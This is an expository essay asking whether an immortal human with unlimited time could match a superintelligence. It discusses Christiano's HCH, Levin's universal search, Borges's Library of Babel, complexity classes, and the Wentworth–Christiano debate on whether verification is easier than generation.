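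Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Some made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" (University of Queensland, 2005). Halford concluded that humans can conceive of at most four dimensions and couldn't understand a five-dimensional world.

That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment. Mathematicians routinely work with five-dimensional spaces by writing five coordinates for each point. The five-way interaction is also easy to calculate on paper. The graph has 32 bars. Subtracting them in pairs gives 16 differences, one for each combination of the other four variables. Repeating this gives 8 numbers, then 4, then 2, then 1, and the last number measures the five-way interaction. This takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers.

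Grouping also helps. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of velocity, which relates three things because it is distance divided by time. A driver can treat it as a single thing by looking at the pointer on a speedometer. But he can't work out from the pointer alone how his speed would change if the same journey took longer. He has to unpack the idea again to do that.

With paper and grouping, the immortal human can handle any number of variables, provided he finds a useful way to group them. There are 115,975 ways to divide ten variables into groups, and trying one a day would take 318 years. For twenty variables there are about 52 trillion ways, which would take about 140 billion years at the same rate. People don't normally try groupings blindly, and seeing which one is useful may be a large part of intelligence.

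### A human thinking for 10,000 years

The phrase "a human thinking for 10,000 years" is unclear, because after a few centuries the person might have become bored, eccentric or insane, and might hold opinions his younger self wouldn't respect. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a model that avoids this problem. A person receives a question and has a limited time, perhaps a few days, to answer it. She can ask a machine any other question, and it gives exactly the answer she would have given under the same conditions, with access to the same machine. Christiano calls this recursive model HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

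Suppose each copy of the person works for an hour and asks ten questions. One copy at the top consults ten, who consult a hundred between them. Nine levels contain about 111 million copies, who together do roughly 12,700 years of work. An hour is too short for a copy to go mad, but it is also too short to learn immunology, whereas the immortal human could spend a century becoming an expert first. Like Turing's clerk, who leaves after every step, each copy knows only what is in the note she receives and the answers that come back.

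HCH works well when a problem divides into parts. To choose a house, one copy could check the safety of one neighbourhood while another checked its prices. With 200 cities, 30 neighbourhoods in each and 20 features to compare, there would be 120,000 small jobs, and other copies could combine the reports. It is much less clear whether a proof or a scientific theory divides as neatly, though experiments on splitting work among people have given some evidence.

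Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* asks whether there are "kinds of reasoning that work but which humans fundamentally can't understand". *Towards formalizing universality* answers with a definition of what it would take for HCH to miss nothing. Call the estimates of two systems E₁ and E₂, and an onlooker's estimates E. The first system dominates the second, in the onlooker's eyes, if for every bounded quantity X

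E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ],

where Φ is any suitably simple fact about the two sets of estimates. If the onlooker learns that the first system puts the chance of rain at 70% and the second puts it at 40%, he goes with 70%. HCH is universal if, with a large enough budget, it dominates every computation in this way, including whatever beliefs someone could reasonably read into a program that never states any.

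Some programs would be fairly easy for HCH to match. If a program predicts well by making deductions from a few axioms, the copies can follow the deductions, see that the axioms led to correct predictions and conclude that the axioms are probably true. A program that simulates a room atom by atom, with two people, Alice and Bob, inside, would be harder to match. The copies would have to work out which patterns of atoms are Alice and Bob before they could learn anything about them.

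### Ramanujan's continued fraction

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* uses the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as a harder test. Ramanujan, who died in 1920, compiled nearly 3,900 results, mostly identities and equations, and credited many of them to his family goddess. Later mathematicians have proved nearly all of the results correct, so explicit reasoning is good enough to check his work. But according to the post, it probably could not have produced that work, because no mathematician since Ramanujan seems to have reasoned as he did.

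Its main example is a puzzle that a friend read to Ramanujan. The houses on a street are numbered from 1 to n, where n is at least 50 and at most 500. The numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right. The task is to find n and x. Ramanujan answered at once with a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He explained that he had known immediately that the answer was a continued fraction. He then asked himself which one, and "the answer came to my mind".

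A patient person can solve this without any insight. The sum of the numbers to the left of house x is x(x − 1)/2. Twice that, plus x, must equal the sum for the whole street, so x² = n(n + 1)/2. He can try 50, 51, 52 and so on until n(n + 1)/2 is a perfect square. On the 239th attempt he reaches 288, which gives 41,616, or 204². The street has 288 houses and the answer is house 204.

The general solution takes a little more algebra. Multiplying both sides by 8 and adding 1 gives (2n + 1)² = 2(2x)² + 1, so the fraction (2n + 1)/(2x) must be very slightly larger than the square root of 2. The continued fraction for that root is 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + ...)), and cutting it off at successive points gives 1/1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, gives a street. For 577/408, 2n + 1 is 577 and 2x is 408, so n is again 288 and x is 204.

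Deliberate reasoning can therefore match Ramanujan on this puzzle, but only because mathematicians had already worked out how continued fractions relate to square roots. The puzzle is much weaker evidence that such reasoning could match his original results, because no comparable theory existed for them.

A commenter on the post suggests how HCH might cope with an AI theorem-prover that worked as Ramanujan did. HCH would find out why the program's guesses were so often right, then reason in the same way. Christiano assumes that this would take only a small multiple of the original computation. If HCH could simulate a computation within N steps, it should be able to dominate it within kN steps, for some small k. The commenter sees no reason to expect this. Understanding the program might first require a good theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and the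 number of steps needed might grow faster than any fixed power of N.

The difference would be enormous in practice. A person who takes ten seconds over each step does about 3 million steps in a year. If k is 10, understanding a year's worth of the program's steps takes ten years. If the time needed grows with the square of N, it takes more than 3 million years. Nobody has shown which is closer to the truth. With unlimited time the difference wouldn't matter, as long as the program could be understood at all.

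The immortal human is worse off than HCH in this dispute because he isn't given the theorem-prover to examine. But he can arrive at Ramanujan's identities without knowing how Ramanujan thought. He can write down every possible identity, shortest first, and look for a proof of each, just as he tried every possible street, starting with 50 houses.

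## Searching all possible answers and locating the right one

Someone who takes the possible identities in order and looks for a proof of each will get stuck at the first false one, because it has no proof and the list of texts to check never ends. The immortal human can avoid this by working in rounds. In the first round he tests the first text as a proof of the first identity. In the second he tests the first two texts on the first two identities, in the third the first three on the first three, and so on. He eventually tests every text on every identity, so he will find a proof of every identity that has one. This requires none of Ramanujan's gifts, only the ability to tell a valid proof from an invalid one.

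A person with unlimited time could list every answer that can be written in a finite number of symbols, such as a drug recipe or an engine design. They would write out every text of one character, then every text of two, and so on, eventually reaching each possible recipe or design.

### Exhaustive search with and without a checker

This search will succeed if the list contains a right answer and the human has a checker that correctly judges every candidate in a finite time. If an infinite list contains no right answer, the search never ends, and the human never learns that there isn't one. When looking for a proof of a mathematical statement, the human can look for a disproof at the same time, so that the search ends if either exists.

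Without a way to check the answers, his list is as useless as the printed sheet of lock codes. He will eventually write down the recipe for a drug that cures the infection, but he will also write down recipes that differ from it by one letter, and he won't know which one works.

Even with a perfect checker, the human wouldn't get far down the list of possible answers in a vast but finite time. Suppose he uses a keyboard with 30 keys and each check takes one second. In a million years he could check every text of up to nine characters. The texts of ten characters would take another 19 million years.

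In the best-known version of this search, monkeys type at random until one of them produces the works of Shakespeare. With unlimited time, success is certain. Woodcock and Falletta, in *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem* (2024), calculated what a finite number of monkeys could type before the heat death of the universe, which they assumed would come in 10^100 years. They imagined 200,000 chimpanzees, about the current population, each pressing one of 30 keys every second, with new typists replacing the old. One chimpanzee has about a 5% chance of typing "bananas" in a working life of just over 30 years. All of them and their replacements together would almost certainly type "I chimp, therefore I am" (23 characters) before the heat death.

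Random typing would almost certainly not produce longer texts before the end of the universe. The chance is about 6.4 × 10^-15,043 for a children's book of 1,800 words and about 6.4 × 10^-7,448,254 for all of Shakespeare, which is about 885,000 words. The expected number of keystrokes for Shakespeare is around 10^7,448,366. The University of Technology Sydney (2024), where both researchers work, called the original theorem true but "somewhat misleading".

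Trying the possibilities in order instead of at random would hardly help the chimpanzees. A typist who never repeats an attempt needs, on average, about half as many attempts, and halving a number that large makes no practical difference.

The story also assumes there is a checker who notices when a chimpanzee has finished *Hamlet*. The obvious way to check is to compare the typing with a printed copy, but that only works for a play somebody has already written. To find a new play as good as *Hamlet*, a reader would have to judge every typescript on its merits.

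### Levin's universal search

The immortal human could list methods for finding answers instead of listing the answers themselves. The computer scientist Leonid Levin developed this idea in a 1973 paper. *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, describes one of the problems in the paper, a number puzzle. The solver gets a grid with whole numbers from 1 to 100 around its edge, along with rules about which numbers may be next to each other, and has to fill in the rest.

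Anyone who has the rules can easily check a finished 12-by-12 grid by going through its 264 pairs of neighbours. But if 100 of the squares start empty, there are 10^200 ways to fill them. A clever method might fill them in minutes. Any such method can be written as a program, so it must be somewhere on a list of all programs.

The human has to run all the programs side by side, because if he tried them one after another, he would get stuck at the first one that never halts. *Universal Search* (2003), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives a simple version for factoring, which means finding a smaller whole number that divides a large one exactly. The first program on the list gets half the computing time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. The search stops when one of them produces a factor.

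In the standard version, which Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes, the share depends on the program's length in bits, or binary digits. A program of L bits gets one part in 2^L of the time, so each extra bit halves its share. (The code has to ensure that no program is the beginning of another, so that the shares add up to no more than the whole.)

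A clerk could carry this out in phases. In phase 10, he runs each 3-bit program for 128 steps and each 9-bit program for 2 steps. In phase 11, he starts again, runs each of these programs for twice as many steps, and runs 10-bit programs for the first time. Whenever a program produces an answer, he checks it. Hutter points out that this check is necessary because an arbitrary program can output anything, so the search is effective only if checking is fast.

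Suppose some program of L bits solves the puzzle in time t, including the time to check its answer. The search gives this program 1/2^L of the total running time, so the program finishes after the search has run for about 2^L × t. Nobody needs to know in advance which program it is or how it works. The factor 2^L does not depend on the puzzle's size, so Levin could claim that his search is as fast as the best possible method, apart from a constant factor and a small addition for reading the input. He gave no proof, but according to *Levin's Great Discoveries*, Vladimir Sazonov eventually worked one out.

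The constant factor is enormous. If the solver is 100 bits long and takes one second to run, the search takes 2^100 seconds. That is about 4 × 10^22 years, or roughly three trillion times the age of the universe. And 100 bits is very short for a program, only 12.5 characters at the usual eight bits per character.

| Length of a solver that takes one second | Time the search takes |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 12 days |
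| 30 bits | 34 years |
| 40 bits | 35,000 years |
| 60 bits | 37 billion years |
| 100 bits | 4 × 10^22 years |

In a million years, a computer running this search could find a solver of up to 44 bits that runs in one second. The immortal human, working only on paper, would do far worse. If the computer does a billion steps a second and he takes ten seconds per step, running a one-second solver would take him 317 years, and in a million years he could find one only if it had no more than 11 bits.

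Hutter found a way to replace the factor of 2^L with a factor of 5. His algorithm spends part of its time listing proofs. When it reaches a proof that a certain program solves the problem within a certain time, it can concentrate on that program instead of spreading its time over all of them. Reaching that proof can take a very long time, because the algorithm may first have to go through all the shorter ones. If the proof it needs is 1,000 bits long, there are about 10^301 texts to go through. An advantage of the method is that it needs only an exact statement of the problem, not a quick way to check each answer. Hutter says it is no help at all for poorly specified problems.

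### Why people manage without it

Mathematicians find proofs in much less than 10^22 years. In his 2021 talk *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin tried to explain how. Human brains evolved for "jumping in trees", not for "writing math articles", so they can't contain a special method for each branch of mathematics. He concludes that people must have some built-in way of guessing that is quite efficient and universal.

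His explanation depends on the language in which the searcher writes the programs. A clumsy language needs more bits to express the same method, and every extra bit doubles the search time. In a language well suited to the problem, the solver might need only 30 bits instead of 100, and the search would take 34 years. Levin suspects that the brain has such a language, because people largely agree on which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome. He admits that this is "just a feeling". It is also an open question whether any search method is close to perfect, or whether every method can be made ten times faster on infinitely many puzzles.

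The theorems that mathematicians have proved are the ones for which human guessing worked, so they are weak evidence of how well it would work on the rest. A superintelligence might have a language in which the solvers of other problems are short. If its version of some solver were 40 bits shorter than the human version, the same search would find it about a trillion times faster. A human with unlimited time would still find that solver, but one with a million years very likely wouldn't.

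### The Library of Babel

In *The Library of Babel* (1941), the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges imagined a completed list of candidates as a library where people live among the books, with one copy of every possible book. Each book has 410 pages of 40 lines, with about 80 characters to a line, which makes 1,312,000 characters per book. The alphabet has 25 symbols (22 letters, the comma, the full stop and the space), so the library holds 25^1,312,000 books, or about 10^1,834,097.

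When the inhabitants realise this, they are overjoyed, because the solution to every personal or world problem must be in one of the rooms. Thousands rush off to find the book that justifies their own lives. None succeeds, and the narrator says that the chance of success "can be computed as zero". One book consists of the letters MCV repeated from beginning to end, and another is nonsense except for a single phrase on its next-to-last page.

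A catalogue of the library in Borges's "The Library of Babel" would not make the right book easier to find, because each book's address would be as long as the book. Bloch (2005), in *The Unimagined*, a mathematician's study of the story, examines what such a catalogue would have to contain if each room held 640 books. There would be so many rooms that a room's number, written in the library's 25 symbols, would take up all but two of the 1,312,000 characters in a book. The shelf and the position on it would take up the other two. Giving a book's location therefore takes as much information as giving its full text.

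The library contains a true catalogue of itself, spread over a huge number of volumes, but it also contains false ones. Bloch notes that the only way to verify a catalogue is to look up every book in it. He thinks an immortal librarian would do better to search the shelves in order than to look for a true catalogue entry, and he concludes that "The Library is its own Catalogue."

Near misses make the right book harder to identify. Every book in the library has 31,488,000 neighbours that differ from it in exactly one character. If a book contains the correct recipe for a drug, with a warning not to heat the mixture, one of its neighbours has "now" in place of "not". Both versions are sensible English, so a reader would need to test the drug or know chemistry to tell which is correct.

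Some books can be described completely in a few words, such as "MCV repeated to the end". But there are so few short texts that fewer than one book in 24 can have a description even one character shorter than itself. Levin's search reaches a long answer early if a short, fast program can produce it. Many of the answers people want may be of this kind, because a design usually follows some principle. But a person who doesn't know the principle still has to find the short program.

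### How many bits it takes to locate an answer

Bits also measure how much evidence it takes to pick out a candidate. A yes-or-no answer that rules out half of the candidates provides one bit. Picking out one candidate among N takes log₂ N bits, because that is how many times someone has to halve N to get down to one. Identifying the right code for a lock with four dials takes about 13 bits, and identifying a particular book in the Library of Babel takes about 6.1 million.

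In *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a lottery with 131,115,985 possible tickets, where locating the winner takes about 27 bits of evidence. A gambler has a box that always beeps for the winning ticket and beeps for a losing one a quarter of the time, so each beep provides two bits. If he tries every ticket, the box will beep for the winner and also for about 33 million losers. With 14 independent boxes he can get 28 bits, but a ticket that makes them all beep has only 2 to 1 odds of being the winner, since a losing ticket may also pass all 14 tests by luck. To be 99% sure, he needs about 34 bits.

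Some searchers get far more bits from each test than others. Someone who tries the codes of the four-dial lock one by one usually rules out a single code each time. A locksmith who can feel each dial catch separately needs to try at most 40 positions, ten for each dial, instead of 10,000 codes. On the twelve-dial lock he needs at most 120, which takes ten minutes instead of 160,000 years. Anyone could feel the dials catch, but the locksmith has an advantage because he knows what the catch means.

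Intelligence, on this view, is largely the ability to propose a short list of candidates that includes the right one. If 10^60 molecules could conceivably be the drug, identifying the right one takes about 199 bits of information. A chemist who gives the laboratory a list of 1,000 molecules that includes the drug has provided about 189 of those bits before the first test, and testing provides the other ten.

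The same measure applies to time. At one test a day, the immortal human can test 365 million molecules in a million years, which covers about 28 bits of the search. He has to supply the other 171 by reasoning. A superintelligence with the same laboratory and a single year can test 365 molecules, which covers between eight and nine bits. It has to supply about 191 by reasoning. A million times as much time therefore makes up for only 20 bits of reasoning. If the human's reasoning falls 50 bits short of the superintelligence's, a million years will almost certainly not be enough.

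Someone who thinks time is enough can reply that the human's reasoning will improve. After a thousand years of tests, he will have noticed which kinds of molecule fail, and he will propose better ones. This is a good reply, and it describes how chemists work. But it assumes that he can see what the failures have in common, and the number of possible patterns is also enormous.

### Answers already in print

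Sometimes the answer is already in print, so nobody needs to generate it. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a medical hypothesis by combining two sets of papers that almost never cited each other. One set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. The other reported that patients with Raynaud's disease, in which the fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have more viscous blood and stickier platelets. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

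He called such cases "undiscovered public knowledge". Every piece was publicly available, but no one had put them together. The result was still only a candidate answer and needed a trial. A small trial published in 1989 found that fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those whose Raynaud's came from another illness.

A more recent case comes from mathematics. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which are still open. In October 2025, researchers used OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to search the literature on these problems, and found papers that already contained solutions to ten the website listed as open.

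Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". By "open", he explained, his website meant only that he personally didn't know of a paper with a solution. Weil deleted his post. (AI systems have since produced new solutions to open problems as well, but these ten were not among them.)

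The corrected claim bears more directly on the immortal human than the original one did. Mathematicians had already solved these problems, and others could check the solutions once they had the papers, but they didn't know where to find them. A paper may solve a problem without mentioning Erdős, or state the result in the terms of another field, so a search for the obvious words will miss it. A human could have done every step, including finding all ten papers by reading patiently.

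A person with unlimited time could eventually read any given research paper, but the number of unread papers would keep growing. Suppose researchers publish three million papers a year, each 8,000 words long. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day gets through 30 papers a day, so reading one year's papers would take 100,000 days, or about 270 years. If research continues at the same rate, more than 800 million new papers will have appeared by then.

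Someone who read every paper once could still miss Swanson's discovery. It depended on seeing two sets of results together, and a person who reads about fish oil in one century and Raynaud's disease in the next may not connect them. Three million papers make 4.5 trillion pairs, and comparing them all at one pair a minute, day and night, would take more than eight million years. A shared term such as "blood viscosity" narrows the search to papers that contain it. Swanson later helped write software that searched this way. It listed possible connections, and a person still had to decide which were worth pursuing.

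### The immortal human's own notes

The immortal human would have the same trouble with his own notes. If he wrote 2,000 words a day, he would have about 730 billion words after a million years, and reading them once would take more than 8,000 years. Most of what he had learned would be in his notes rather than his memory.

Looking up a page the human has written is much easier than finding a book in the Library of Babel. At 500 words a page, he has about 1.5 billion pages, so 31 bits are enough to locate any of them. If each sheet of his index has 100 entries, each pointing to another sheet, he can reach any page in five steps. The addresses are short because he has written only a tiny fraction of the possible pages, and he did most of the selecting when he decided what was worth writing down.

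But an index only helps someone who knows what to look up. If he recorded the effects of fish oil 300,000 years ago and is now working on Raynaud's disease, he has no reason to look up "fish oil". He may have already solved the problem under a name he no longer uses. Comparing every page with every other, at one pair a minute, would take about two trillion years. He could reduce this by rereading and reorganising his notes as he went, as scholars do when they write textbooks, but that would take time away from new research.

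The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* takes the point further with an ant that has billions of years and "galaxies of notebooks". The ant could perhaps come to understand human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks, not in the ant. The essay also asks how the ant became able to use notebooks well. The immortal human is far better off than the ant because he can read his notes and knows how to index them, but he can still keep only a few pages in mind at a time and has to choose which ones to read.

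## What can be checked, and what checking costs

An exhaustive search needs a way to check each candidate answer, and some answers are much easier to check than others. Multiplying two numbers is enough to confirm that they are the factors of a third, but a car driven for a year without trouble may still have defects.

Computer scientists sort questions by how fast the work of answering them grows as the questions get longer. They call a method efficient if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. An inefficient method might take twice as many steps for each extra symbol. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some efficient method can answer.

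### Answers with a certificate

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of extra information that makes the answer quick to check. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) uses 1591 as an example. A person who looks for a factor between 2 and 40 by dividing 1591 by each prime in turn gets a remainder eleven times before reaching 37. Someone who already has the 37 needs only one multiplication, 43 × 37 = (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1,600 − 9 = 1,591.

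The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. Suppose a 1,000-digit number is the product of two 500-digit primes. If the immortal human has the two primes, he can multiply them the way he learned at school, with 250,000 single-digit multiplications and about as many additions. At ten seconds per step, this takes him two months. If he doesn't have them and tries every possible divisor, he may have to do nearly 10^500 divisions. The fastest known method for ordinary computers is much faster than that, but Aaronson still classes it as inefficient.

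A factorisation can also certify a "no". If the question is whether 1591 has a factor between 2 and 30, the factorisation 37 × 43 shows that it doesn't, because both factors are prime, which can be checked efficiently. Most questions in NP don't seem to have certificates for both answers.

### Claims about every case

Suppose a railway signal box has 40 switches, and its designer claims that no setting of them gives two trains a green light for the same stretch of track. One bad setting would refute the claim, and anyone can check a setting in a minute by moving the switches and looking at the lights. But confirming the claim this way would mean checking all 2^40 settings, about 1.1 trillion, which would take about two million years at one a minute.

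Questions like this belong to co-NP, the class in which every "no" answer has a certificate that is quick to check. Some flawless designs also have a short proof that they are flawless. For example, if both lights get their current through one switch that can feed only one of them at a time, an inspector can ignore the other 39 switches. Most computer scientists doubt that every flawless design has such a short proof.

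Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a real search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long on a mathematical map. Anyone with the data can check the length by adding up the distances, which would take the immortal human 17 days at one distance a minute. Proving that no route was shorter took another fourteen months. By June 2003 researchers had proved that none could be shorter than 855,528 units, and in May 2004 they raised that bound to the length of Helsgaun's route. The work took the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer.

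The number of possible round trips has nearly 99,000 digits, so instead of comparing them one by one, the researchers found arguments that ruled out enormous numbers of routes at once. Even so, if their computer did a billion steps a second, a person repeating the work on paper would need about 850 billion years.

### Moves that win against every reply

In one game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With 21 counters, the winning first move is to take one, which leaves 20. After each of the opponent's turns, the first player then takes enough to make the two turns add up to four, so the pile goes from 20 to 16, 12, 8, 4 and 0. This rule covers every reply and is simple enough for a child to check.

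Most games have no such rule. The claim that a move wins means that every possible reply has a good answer, that every reply to that answer has one too, and so on to the end of the game. Winning one game with the move therefore does not prove the claim. If the opponent has 20 possible replies at each of ten turns, there are about 10 trillion lines of play. A person with a complete list of answers who played out one line a minute would need more than 19 million years to check them all.

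With unlimited time, a person could settle whether White can force a win in chess, and he would not need much paper. He could play the lines one after another on the same board, keeping a note of which reply he had reached at each turn. PSPACE is the class of questions that some method can answer in this way, using an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the method takes.

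### Programs that never halt

A program can search for positive whole numbers that satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n greater than 2, and halt when it finds some. Someone who started running it by hand in 1700 would have seen only that it hadn't halted yet. In 1994 the mathematician Andrew Wiles completed a proof that no such numbers exist, so the program never halts.

A proof can settle infinitely many cases in a finite number of steps, and checking it doesn't require going through the cases. In November 2026, a computer took a day to certify a proof about 17 million lines long, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But no method solves the halting problem, so for some programs the immortal human could search forever without finding a proof of whether the program halts.

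### What P versus NP asks

Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. The P versus NP problem is whether the reverse is also true, meaning that every question whose "yes" answers are quick to check is also quick to answer. Aaronson compares P equalling NP to a world in which anyone able to appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. Nearly all specialists assume that P and NP are different.

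Some questions in NP are NP-complete, which means that an efficient method for any one of them would give an efficient method for all of NP. Two examples are whether a round trip through a list of cities exists within a given distance, and whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. The logician Kurt Gödel raised the second in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann in 1956. A person can answer it by trying all the texts of that length, but for 1,000 binary digits there are 2^1000 of them. Gödel wrote that if a machine could answer the question in roughly n or n² steps, it could replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. The immortal human could then find proofs of reasonable length in far less than a million years, with only enough insight to follow the method.

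As of December 2026, the P versus NP problem was still open. Eurasia Review reports that in October OpenAI and Anthropic announced methods for 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem about choosing true or false for each of many variables so that a long list of conditions holds. The claimed methods are faster than many researchers thought possible, but they don't settle whether an efficient one exists. In November both companies published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a similar statement about calculations with polynomials. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that Anthropic's proof had passed checks by three independent programs, but that there was no public record of mathematicians checking it in full. A proof of VP ≠ VNP doesn't prove P ≠ NP. But Root.cz reports that after this run of results, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof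 of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

A proof of P ≠ NP would leave the main question of the thought experiment open. With unlimited time, the human can answer every question in NP by trying every possible certificate, whether or not P = NP. If he had only a million years, P ≠ NP would limit both him and the superintelligence. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson's remark that robots wouldn't need to solve arbitrary NP problems efficiently to defeat humanity, but would only need better imperfect methods than ours.

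### Hard problems and single questions

Results about NP-complete problems concern methods that work on every instance, including the hardest, as instances get longer without limit. We can infer very little from them about one particular instance. For a single yes-or-no question, a very fast program that gives the right answer always exists, because one program can print "yes" and another can print "no", and the difficulty is knowing which of the two is right.

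The definition of "efficient" also leaves out the actual number of steps. Aaronson notes that a method that takes n^10,000 steps counts as efficient, while one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps does not. For a question of 1,000 symbols, the first method takes 10^30,000 steps and the second about one. If someone proved that P equals NP by finding a method like the first, the method would be no use even to a person with a million years.

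In practice, people often solve large instances of NP-complete problems. *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions an exact solution to the traveling salesman problem for 85,900 cities, and a world tour of 1,904,711 places that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Programs that solve problems like 3-SAT are routine tools in computer security. These successes depend on regularities in the instances or on accepting a nearly optimal answer.

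A person can sometimes see such a regularity at once. Aaronson gives the example of placing 1,001 pigeons in 1,000 holes with no more than one to a hole. Anyone can see that this is impossible, but many standard programs, given the problem as a list of true-or-false conditions, try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. A superintelligence might see regularities that no human has noticed, and the theory doesn't rule this out.

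*10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in concluding that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or humans. One view in the discussion below it is that a superintelligence will be unable to break some ciphers. This seems reasonable, because cipher designers deliberately choose problem instances without usable regularities. Although the theory doesn't guarantee that a particular instance is hard, that doesn't mean the instance is easy.

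### The dispute between Wentworth and Christiano

John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment, argues in the post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking is not always easier than finding. His counterexample is that writing a program that halts is trivial, such as one that prints 1 and stops, but no method can check for every program whether it halts. P versus NP has helped give people the impression that checking is easier in general. He thinks the correct lesson from NP is the much less impressive claim that checking is easier than finding among questions that are easy to check.

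Paul Christiano, who proposed HCH, replied that most people get this impression from everyday life. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. In his view, Wentworth's example shows only that making something with a property can be easier than judging borderline cases. For example, it is easy to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making it twelve inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches is hard to measure, but a customer who receives one can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts can reject any program whose halting is hard to check.

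This is a good reply as long as some good answers are easy to check. Many programs that halt can easily be seen to halt, but there may be no cure for an infection that can easily be seen to work. A person who rejected every drug whose effects he couldn't work out in advance might reject all the cures.

Wentworth also argued that flaws can be hidden, because a checker has to cope with any input and a hostile author can look for one that fools it. He said reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. If missing one carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that if authors faced the same penalty for their mistakes, nobody would feel competent to write papers either. He agreed that checking arbitrary software for security is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker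 can hide a weakness in one place and the defender has to look everywhere. But he said a weakness is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. He had looked at some results from a contest for programs that conceal malicious behaviour, and he thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they were explained.

Wentworth objected that people wouldn't notice cases where a flaw is hard to confirm even after it has been explained, so the lack of known examples proves little. In reply, Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm and seeing how common they are. Another participant pointed out that repairing confirmed flaws one after another doesn't show that none are left.

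Flaws can also stay hidden even when the author isn't hostile. Wentworth mentions having a sore neck at his desk and realising only later that the screen's position made him hold his head at an awkward angle. It is easy to check that a chair supports a person's weight, but much harder to notice what it does to their back over ten years.

Some participants objected that the slogan "verification is easier than generation" mixes different tasks. "Generating" can mean solving a given problem or making any object with a given property. "Verifying" can mean deciding from scratch whether an object has the property or checking a supplied proof that it does. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recognising that the result is a product of exactly two primes seems hard. It becomes easy if the two primes are supplied as a certificate. One participant added that if the question is fixed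 and any valid kind of certificate is allowed, checking can never be harder than finding the answer, because the checker can always find the answer himself.

Wentworth has shown that there is no general law that checking is easier than making. Christiano has shown that people often don't need such a law, because they can choose what to accept and insist on reasons they can follow. Neither has shown how many of the answers people want most come in a form that is easy to check. The contest is weak evidence on this, because its entrants wrote short programs whose tricks they could explain afterwards.

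Even though the immortal human writes his own candidates, an exhaustive list contains everything a hostile author could have written. If any candidate can fool his checker, he will eventually reach it.

### The effect of false acceptances

A checker that occasionally accepts a bad candidate can make an exhaustive search almost useless. Suppose one candidate in a billion is good, and the checker accepts every good candidate and one bad candidate in 10,000. If the human checks a trillion candidates, the checker will accept all 1,000 good ones and about 100 million bad ones. Only about one accepted candidate in 100,000 is good, and the human can't tell which from the check.

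In general, let g be the share of candidates that are good, a the chance that the checker accepts a good candidate, and f the chance that it accepts a bad one. The share of accepted candidates that are good is

g × a / (g × a + (1 − g) × f).

In the example, g is 10^-9, a is 1 and f is 10^-4, so 1 in 100,001 accepted candidates is good. The formula doesn't include the number of candidates checked, so checking more of them doesn't change this proportion. If the human checks a thousand trillion candidates instead of a trillion, he will accept a million good ones and about 100 billion bad ones. To be 99% sure that an accepted candidate is good, he would need a checker that accepts no more than about one bad candidate in 100 billion.

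Rejecting good candidates matters much less than accepting bad ones. If f is zero, every accepted candidate is good, so a checker that rejects half of the good ones only doubles the average length of the search.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this problem with language models that wrote short computer programs. The checker was a small set of tests for each task, and a much larger set of hidden tests showed which of the accepted programs were correct. On one collection of tasks, each model wrote at least 200 programs per task. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the small set and failed the larger one. For example, one program was supposed to keep only the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the small set because those tests contained only whole numbers.

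Even with unlimited attempts, some of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study. Stroebl and colleagues also calculated that if accepting a faulty program did four times as much harm as accepting a correct one did good, the best limit for each of the four models they compared was five attempts or fewer, even if attempts were free.

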